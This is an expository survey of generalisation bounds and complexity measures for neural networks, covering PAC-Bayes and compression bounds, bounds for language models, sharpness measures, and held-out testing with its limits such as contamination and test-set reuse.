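PAC-Bayes bounds combine "probably approximately correct" guarantees with a Bayesian-style prior. The prior P is a distribution over models that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution, Q, and draws a new model from it for every prediction. If R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the average true error and average training error of models drawn from Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

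R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that P gave little weight. The other logarithm is only about 9 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

This divergence replaces the size of the model class in the bound. Suppose P gives equal weight to every model in a finite set H. If Q always picks the same model, the divergence is ln|H|, as in the bound for finite sets. If Q spreads evenly over a tenth of the models, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, however many models there are. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 0.01. The complexity term can therefore be small even for a huge class, if P puts a reasonable share of its weight on models that fit the data.

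For networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions over the weights. If a weight has mean w₀ and variance λ under P, and mean w and variance s under Q, it adds

½ [ s/λ + (w − w₀)²/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s) ]

to the divergence. A weight whose distribution stays the same adds nothing, and one whose mean moves by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5. A weight that stays at the prior mean but can vary by only 1% of the prior standard deviation adds 4.1. With a million such weights and 50,000 examples, the complexity term is about 6.4. Fixing a weight exactly makes the divergence infinite. The bound can be small only if most weights can vary almost as freely as under the prior without raising the training error much.

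### A randomised network on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, produced what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. They used 55,000 MNIST images with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network with stochastic gradient descent until it fits the training data almost perfectly.
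2. Put a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each.
3. Adjust the means and variances over 200,000 updates to minimise the training loss of the randomised network plus the complexity term.
4. Estimate the randomised network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, and calculate the bound.

They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. The divergence therefore measures how far training moved the weights rather than how large they are. They chose the prior's variance after training, which is valid because they picked it from a list fixed in advance and divided δ among the entries.

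| Hidden layers and labels | Parameters | Test error, original | Test error, randomised | Divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units, true | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units, true | 1.2 million | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units, true | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Above 100% |

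For the first network, the square-root formula would give about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% from a tighter version, which limits the divergence between two coin tosses, one with the training error as its probability and the other with the true error:

R̂ ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The right-hand side is about 0.094. With a training error of 2.8%, the largest true error that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%. This version helps most when the training error is close to zero.

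The bounds apply only to the randomised networks, which make about twice as many test errors as the originals. The original weights lie well inside the region that Q covers, but a bound on the average error over that region doesn't bound the error at a particular point in it. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that extending the bounds from randomised networks to ordinary ones may require additional structure.

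### Short descriptions

A compressed network can get a guarantee without randomisation, from Wilson's bound. Suppose a fixed code describes each possible compressed network with a string of bits, and each extra bit halves the prior weight. For a C-bit description, ln(1/P(h)) is then about C ln 2, plus a small charge for stating the length. With the common charge of 2 ln C, the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

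With 50,000 examples, a description of 1,000 bytes gives a complexity term of about 0.24. A million 32-bit parameters take up 4 megabytes, so they must be compressed about 4,000-fold to reach that term. With the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a description of 108 kilobytes gives a term of 0.5.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied this idea with existing compression software in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. The software sets most weights to zero and limits the rest to a few shared values. The description then consists of the positions of the non-zero weights, the list of shared values, and the index of each non-zero weight's value in that list.

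Such a description is still more detailed than necessary, because slightly different weights would make nearly the same predictions. Zhou and colleagues therefore add random noise to the non-zero weights and subtract a corresponding amount from the divergence. Their guarantee applies to the compressed network with this noise added.

Zhou and colleagues report the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet. Non-vacuous is a weak standard, because any bound below 100% error meets it, and random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. But they present the bound mainly as evidence that compressibility is relevant to generalisation, not as an estimate of the error.

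Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues made the compression part of the training in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). As Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) describe in *Bound to Disagree*, the method trains the network within a small subspace of its parameters and then quantises the result, which means rounding each number to one of a few levels. The full parameters are

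θ = θ₀ + Mz

where θ₀ are the starting parameters, M is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector. Training changes only z. Anyone can regenerate M from the same random seed, so the description needs to include only z. If z has 1,000 entries of 3 bits each, it takes up 3,000 bits whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is about 0.14. The guarantee again covers an altered network, because training all the parameters would have given a different one.

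### Priors learned from data

The prior may depend on data, as long as the bound doesn't use the same data. An analyst can train a network on the first half of a dataset, centre the prior on the result, and calculate the bound on the second half. The final network is then closer to the prior, which tightens the bound, but using only half as many examples loosens it.

Bazinet and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained it on half of the training data, then used the other half to train a compressed update. The final network had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%, but the update took only about 30 bytes, less than eight 32-bit numbers. They note that after the first half the model "only marginally improves", if at all. The bound is therefore little more than a test of a nearly finished network on new data.

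Their randomised networks show the same pattern. After training on 60% or 70% of the data, the divergence was 1.6, compared with thousands in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. The test error was 11.3% and the bound was 14.0%.

A pretrained language model can also supply the prior. Madras and colleagues searched for a prompt that made Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, recognise hate speech without changing the model itself. The prior weight of a prompt was the probability that a language model assigned to its text, so short, natural prompts added only a small penalty to the bound. The table shows three of their prompts, with every bound recalculated for 160 examples.

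| How they chose the prompt | Text that defined the prior | Log-probability of the prompt | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy alone | Handwritten description of the task | −83 | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| For the lowest bound | Handwritten description of the task | −17 | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| For the lowest bound | Text learned from earlier prompts | −29 | 10.4% | 58.7% |

The prompt with the lowest bound was "Is this hate speech?" The longer prompt optimised for accuracy did worse on new comments, which suggests that the prior helped prevent overfitting. But a prior learned from data gave a worse bound than a sentence written by hand.

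The prior must also be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, which is hard to check for a pretrained model. The hate speech comments come from a public dataset, and if the pretraining data included them with their labels, the theorem would no longer apply.

### Bounds for language models

Smoothing the predictions solves the problem that a language model's usual loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), also by Lotfi and colleagues, mixes the model's probability p for each token with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

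(1 − α)p + α/V

No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the limit is about 19 bits with α = 0.1 and 16.6 bits with α = 0.5. More smoothing lowers the limit but makes the model worse. For a token that the model predicts with certainty, smoothing raises the loss from zero to 0.15 bits with α = 0.1 and to 1 bit with α = 0.5.

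To handle models with billions of parameters, Lotfi and colleagues combined subspace training with LoRA in a method called SubLoRA. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of rank 4 have about 33,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. SubLoRA generates those entries from a still shorter vector, which it quantises. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal object that compressing the weights this severely makes the language model substantially worse.

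The simplest way to deal with dependent tokens is to treat a whole passage as one example, which wastes most of the data. A later bound by Lotfi and colleagues counts each token as an example instead. Bounds of this kind compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever that text is, so the running sum of the differences is a martingale. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for martingales that doesn't require independence.

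In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens, this lowers the limit on the error-rate gap from 4.4 to 0.14. For a loss with a range of 19 bits, that is about 2.6 bits per token. However, the guarantee now concerns new next tokens for contexts already in the training text. It doesn't directly cover performance on new documents, which is what most people mean by generalisation.

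This term doesn't shrink with scale if the data grow only in proportion to the model. At 4 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, the term is about 5 bits per token at any model size. Larger models can still have smaller gaps if their parameters can be rounded more coarsely without much loss in accuracy, or if their losses vary less and the bound uses the variance instead of the full range.

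### Counting internal features

The sparse-autoencoder bound of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal does not require compressing the weights. They collect a pool of the features that appear in a calibration text, restrict the model to that pool, and measure its loss on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens. The bound is the sum of the measured loss, the loss from inserting the autoencoder, a penalty for sequences that need features outside the pool, and a term for the number of possible pools. All values in the table are in bits per token.

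| Model | Calibration tokens | Measured loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

With 32,000 calibration tokens, the rate at which GPT-2 needed features outside the pool rose from 1.2% to 32.9%. The bound assigns the maximum loss of 16.6 bits to each of these cases, which accounts for the whole increase of 5.3 bits. The measured losses and bounds are for predictions smoothed with α = 0.5, so half the weight in every prediction comes from a uniform distribution.

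Nearly 7 bits of GPT-2's better bound come from the term for the number of possible feature pools, mostly because the formula overestimates that number. The pool contains 24,399 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, so choosing it amounts to choosing which 177 to leave out. The logarithm of the number of possible choices is about 1,050, but the bound's approximation gives about 24,600. Using the exact count would reduce the term to 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3 bits.

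This correction also weakens the argument that sparsity explains the model's generalisation. With the exact count, the term disappears if the pool contains every feature, and a bound that does not restrict the features cannot show that using few of them helps. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal similarly object to using the model's own neurons, because a bound with all the neurons in the pool would be valid but would not explain anything.

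### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the problems of unbounded losses and dependent tokens. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem counts as one example, and an answer is usually either right or wrong. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derive bounds for this setting in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

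The main theoretical difficulty is that the model chooses its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. The sampling can be rewritten as drawing random numbers from a fixed distribution, adding them to the model's token scores and picking the token with the highest total. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the parameters, so the usual argument applies.

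To get a short description, they first train a teacher, which is Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA update. They then train a student to imitate it, using the same base model and an update of only 3,984 numbers. Rounded to five levels, these numbers take up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or at most about a kilobyte. The prior can depend on the base model, so the bound's complexity penalty counts only the update.

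For mathematics, the update has 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 training problems, so the formula gives a complexity term of about 7.7 percentage points. Estimating the student's training accuracy from 4,096 of those problems, with 64 answers each, adds about 3 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

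These are the tightest results for a language model in this section, but they cover only the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training a small update with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. Rank-1 LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter model gave only vacuous bounds.

The 2.5 million database questions cover 16,583 databases, so the guarantee applies to more questions from the same source, not to unfamiliar databases. As with the hate speech prompts, it also requires that the base model did not see the problems in pretraining. This is far from certain, because some of them come from well-known public collections.

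### Leaving the trained network unaltered

Bazinet and colleagues obtain a guarantee for an ordinary network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. If the network f misclassifies an input, either the surrogate h is wrong too, or the two disagree. Therefore

true error of f ≤ true error of h + rate of disagreement between f and h

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error. Estimating the disagreement rate requires only unlabelled examples, but neither network can have been trained on them. Bazinet and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and for both datasets they set aside a fifth of the training data to estimate this rate. The table gives upper bounds on these networks' error.

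| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate trained on examples picked one after another | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Surrogate trained on the best non-random subset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Bound from a partition of the inputs, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
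| Bound from the size of the weights, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸% | 4 × 10²¹% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

A poor surrogate loosens the bound twice, because its errors count once in its error rate and again as disagreement with the better network. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0%, so its predictions must have differed from the ResNet-18's on at least 9.2% of inputs. The bound therefore could not fall below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

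The partition method comes from a 2025 paper by Than and Phan, whose title refers to non-vacuous bounds "without any modification to the trained models". Bazinet and colleagues describe the original guarantees as vacuous. In their comparison, they calculated the partition on held-out data, which improved the result, but the bound for CIFAR-10 was still no better than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten equally common classes. The bound was also nearly the same for both datasets, although the measured error was more than ten times as high on CIFAR-10. This is strong evidence that the method provides little information about these two networks, but Bazinet and colleagues changed the setup, so it isn't an exact test of Than and Phan's results.

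Surrogates also gave bounds below the maximum loss of 0.18 for two language models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or not. DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower measured loss, 0.010, but a much higher bound, 0.152, because its surrogate was worse.

The disagreement rate can be useful even when neither model has a bound of its own. Engineers often quantise a model to make it faster, and Bazinet and colleagues guaranteed that the error of a 4-bit version was at most about 2 percentage points above that of the original. This may be the method's most practical result, since engineers need to know how much quantising could increase the error, and the guarantee requires no surrogate with a short description.

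### A guarantee is not an explanation

All these bounds hold under their assumptions, whatever the reason a network generalises. To explain why ordinary training works, a bound would have to use a property of the trained network itself, and someone would have to show that training tends to produce that property.

Dziugaite and Roy argue that a property of a trained network explains its generalisation only if it gives a non-vacuous bound, because otherwise the property doesn't imply low error. They found such a property for networks trained on MNIST, whose weights lie in a large region of low training error. They leave open whether stochastic gradient descent must end in such a region. Zhou and colleagues likewise say it is still an open question which properties allow deep networks to be compressed so well.

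There is good evidence that these properties are related to generalisation. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the divergence was 39 times as large with random labels as with true ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much a model that tends to overfit can be compressed, and found that networks trained on more random labels needed more bits to encode.

Dziugaite and Roy's bound detects memorisation, but separating true labels from random ones is an easy test. The bound would have been a poor guide to choosing between the networks they trained on true labels, because the network with the highest bound had a lower test error than the one with the lowest bound.

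Making a bound tighter can also make it less informative about training. The lowest bound for the unaltered ResNet-18 came from testing a surrogate on data it hadn't seen, and used no measure of complexity. The 30-byte update explains almost nothing about how the network learned to classify images, because nearly all the learning happened before the update and the bound doesn't cover it. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16% is much looser relative to the measured error, but it starts from random weights, so it has to account for everything the network learned.

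## Complexity measures compared with a held-out test set

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. If it limits one network's error to 300% and another's to 400%, it guarantees nothing about either, but an engineer might use it to pick the better one. Many researchers therefore test how well the quantities behind the bounds rank networks. These quantities, called complexity measures, are calculated from a trained network and its training data, without held-out examples, and should be lower for networks with a smaller generalisation gap.

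### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), with three values for each, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They then calculated more than 40 complexity measures.

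Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Comparing all pairs at once can be misleading. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, so a measure that ranked networks by depth and ordered those of equal depth at random would have a correlation of 0.36. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, averaged it for each setting, and then averaged the seven results, which lowers the depth-based measure's score to 0.11.

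| Measure | Average over the seven settings | Changes in depth | Changes in dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Bound based on sharpness | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Path norm | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Size of the weights | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
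| Number of parameters | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |

A score of 0.52 means that the measure ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly, compared with 28% for the spectral bound. The network with the higher spectral bound therefore usually had the smaller generalisation gap. The bound rose with depth while the gap shrank, and more dropout also narrowed the gap but increased most of the norms. The result for distance from the starting weights is also a problem for theory, because several bounds are lower for networks that stay close to those weights.

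A correlation doesn't show that a measure affects generalisation. A higher learning rate might reduce both sharpness and the gap without either causing the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore also scored each measure from 0 to 1 on how much information it gives about the gap when up to two of the settings are already known. The adjusted sharpness again came first, but scored only 0.05. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added to it scored 0.16.

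### The worst comparison instead of the average

A measure can do well on average and still be wrong every time in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by its worst failure. Each comparison is between two configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as three layers against four. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each configuration, which gives 100 pairs, and calculated how often a measure ordered the pairs wrongly. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was within the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

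They tested 24 measures with about 1.6 million rankings. Every measure ordered all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison. Because a single bad comparison is enough to fail this severe standard, they also looked at each setting separately. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, although some products of norms increased with more data in small, shallow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted it in some comparisons, and almost all of that measure's failures were on CIFAR-10.

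Even the averages differed from the earlier study's. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas the path norm had previously scored 0.93. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies trained different networks. Most of the earlier networks used dropout, for example, and theirs didn't. A measure's success in one collection of networks is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

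### Why sharpness is hard to define

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Researchers measure it by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the average rise in loss under random parameter changes, or the largest rise within a fixed distance. Intuitively, new data shift the loss surface a little, and the loss at a flat minimum stays low after such a shift. Flat minima also help keep PAC-Bayes bounds small.

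Two networks that compute the same function can have very different sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this by rescaling the layers of a ReLU network. Suppose a network with one weight per layer outputs w₂·max(0, w₁x). Its only training example has x = 1 and the correct answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Multiplying w₁ by 10 makes the hidden unit's output ten times as large for every input. Dividing w₂ by 10 cancels this exactly, so neither the training error nor the test error changes.

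| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature along w₁ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along w₂ | 1 | 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Loss after increasing w₂ by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A factor of 1,000 would raise the curvature along w₂ to a million, so a large enough factor can make any such network arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum doesn't help either. The pairs with w₁w₂ = 1 form an infinitely long curve, and Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around it has infinite volume, so every minimum of such a network is equally flat by this measure.

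So sharp minima don't always generalise badly. But ordinary training probably seldom produces such lopsided layers, so sharpness could still rank ordinarily trained networks by how well they generalise.

One possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues proposed this measure, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021, and it gives the same value for both networks. It still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a classifier fits its training data, multiplying its last layer by a large number drives both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted label. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation across the classes removes this dependence.

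### Adaptive sharpness in modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They used three collections that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
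- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate ones, and the flatter models did worse on altered versions of the dataset, such as sketches.
- 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, differing only in their random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04.

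They then trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to check whether dataset size or architecture explained these results. For ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

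Sharpness correlated mainly with the learning rate, and higher rates gave flatter minima. High rates often help when training a ResNet from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features from pretraining. This may be why the flatter CLIP models did worse on unfamiliar images.

The best definition of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a simple network in which pairs of weights multiply to give the coefficients of a linear model. With suitable scaling, its average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both equal 1. For (½, ½, ½, ½), the average sharpness is 2 and the worst-case sharpness is ½, so the first model is flatter on average but the second is flatter in the worst case. A small sum suggests good generalisation if the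 outcome depends on only a few of the inputs, and a small maximum does if it depends about equally on many.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Small changes in training can greatly alter a complexity measure while the test error barely changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on growing subsets of Fashion MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and had no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training labels, falling slowly with SGD and rising with Adam at the original rate.

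The PAC-Bayes measure from the earlier studies was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differ widely. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how quickly the error fell with more data. But it doesn't use the trained weights, so it can't be used to tell which of two training methods gave the better network.

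*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), considers sharpness together with a second measure, such as the size of the weights or of the network's outputs. Earlier studies had used a fixed formula to combine the two into one number. Cheng and colleagues instead compare only pairs of networks in which one is lower on both measures, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. Of the 16 combinations they tried, suitable ones explained generalisation well in many settings, though not all. Measuring sharpness with larger changes to the weights often worked much better than using the curvature at the minimum.

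These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but the count leaves out every pair in which the two measures point in opposite directions. An engineer would also have to know beforehand which combination and which size of change to use. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports a stronger correlation with the gap than other sharpness measures, but its measure has an adjustable parameter, set to whichever value made the reported correlations highest. Anyone choosing between new networks would have to set that parameter without knowing their gaps.

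### A limit on what training data can reveal

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no measure can estimate the true error accurately in every case if it uses only the training set, the trained classifier and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such measure is reliably within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

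A simple case shows where that number comes from. Suppose there are 20,000 possible images, all equally common, and a class of networks that can label them in every possible way. Two algorithms each train a network from this class on 10,000 of the images, and both networks fit those images perfectly. One network also happens to label the rest correctly, so its true error is 0. The other gets half of the rest wrong, so its true error is 25%. If the true labels could be anything, there is no way to tell which network is which from the training set and the networks themselves. An estimate of 12.5% is off by 12.5 percentage points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

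An estimate that also uses the details of the learning algorithm can avoid this problem, but Gastpar and colleagues show that it has another. Suppose a rule labels each input by whether a hidden selection of its binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two such rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than digits, several rules fit the data, so an algorithm has to favour some of them. Its error is 0 if it picks the true rule and 50% otherwise, and the training data is often not enough to tell which. In a version with 11 possible labels, no estimate is within 45 percentage points of the true error more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So if an algorithm learns some of these rules well, no bound on its error can be tight for all of them.

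Both theorems concern accuracy across all distributions, and the first also covers all algorithms. They don't show that a bound must be loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound specify the distributions or algorithms for which it should be tight. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, and about whether it matters that a bound is tight in every case.

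### What 10,000 fresh examples guarantee

A held-out set supplies the information that the training data lack. In the example with 20,000 images, a few dozen fresh labels would almost certainly distinguish the two networks. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold only for the one network being tested, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points. It is 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 0.4 points with 100,000. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the margin is the same for networks of any size. If the held-out error is low, an exact calculation gives a smaller margin. For a network that gets 5% of 10,000 examples wrong, the upper limit is about 5.4%, compared with 6.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

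The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 give an upper limit of 7.0% on the error of the ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues tested, compared with 17.4% for their lowest bound.

A small held-out set can match the best complexity measure at ranking networks. In the seven-setting test by Jiang and colleagues, adjusted sharpness scored 0.52, and the true generalisation gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added scored 0.49. A test set of about 320 images gives that much noise for a network with an error rate of 15%. When they ranked all the networks at once, the noisy gap scored 0.71 and adjusted sharpness scored 0.48.

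Labelled examples in a held-out set can't be used for training. Someone with 160 labelled examples who sets aside half of them gets a margin of 13.7 points and has 80 left to train on. A held-out error also doesn't explain anything. Dziugaite and colleagues note that it depends on every detail of the weights and the data, so it can't be used to predict the error of a network with another layer or twice the training data. To find that error, someone has to train and test the new network.

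### Reuse, contamination and new kinds of input

The 1.2-point margin holds for a network chosen without using the test set. If an engineer trains 1,000 networks, tests them all on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the formula for a finite set of models applies with |H| = 1,000, and the margin grows to 2.2 points. For a million networks it is only 2.9 points.

Reusing the test set does more damage when each result influences what the engineer tries next. After 1,000 yes-or-no answers from the test set, the engineer could have ended up with any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks, and the same formula gives a margin of 19 points. Suppose the engineer makes 1,000 classifiers that guess at random between two labels, and reverses the predictions of each one that scores below 50% on the test set. A majority vote of these classifiers would get about 60% of the test examples right, but only 50% of new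 ones. Engineers can avoid this by making all their choices on a separate validation set and using the test set once.

Contamination means that test examples, or copies of them, were in the training data. If a model has a true error of 30% but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions, its measured error is 24%, and no margin of error calculated from the number of test examples accounts for the difference. Contamination is hard to rule out for models trained on large parts of the web.

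In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which language models fix real software bugs. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model's score could therefore be too high because of memorised answers or too low because of faulty checks. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

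A held-out set also measures error only on inputs from the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose a network has a 5% error rate on its test set, but a tenth of its inputs in use are of a kind that the test set doesn't contain. Its overall error could then be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. The 50 copies of BERT in the study by Andriushchenko and colleagues had nearly the same error on ordinary test sentences. On one set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as matching words, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, which a larger set of ordinary test sentences would not have revealed.

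Generalisation bounds have the same limitation. Engineers can label a random sample of the inputs the network receives in use and apply the same formula to get a margin for those inputs. They need a new sample whenever the inputs change.
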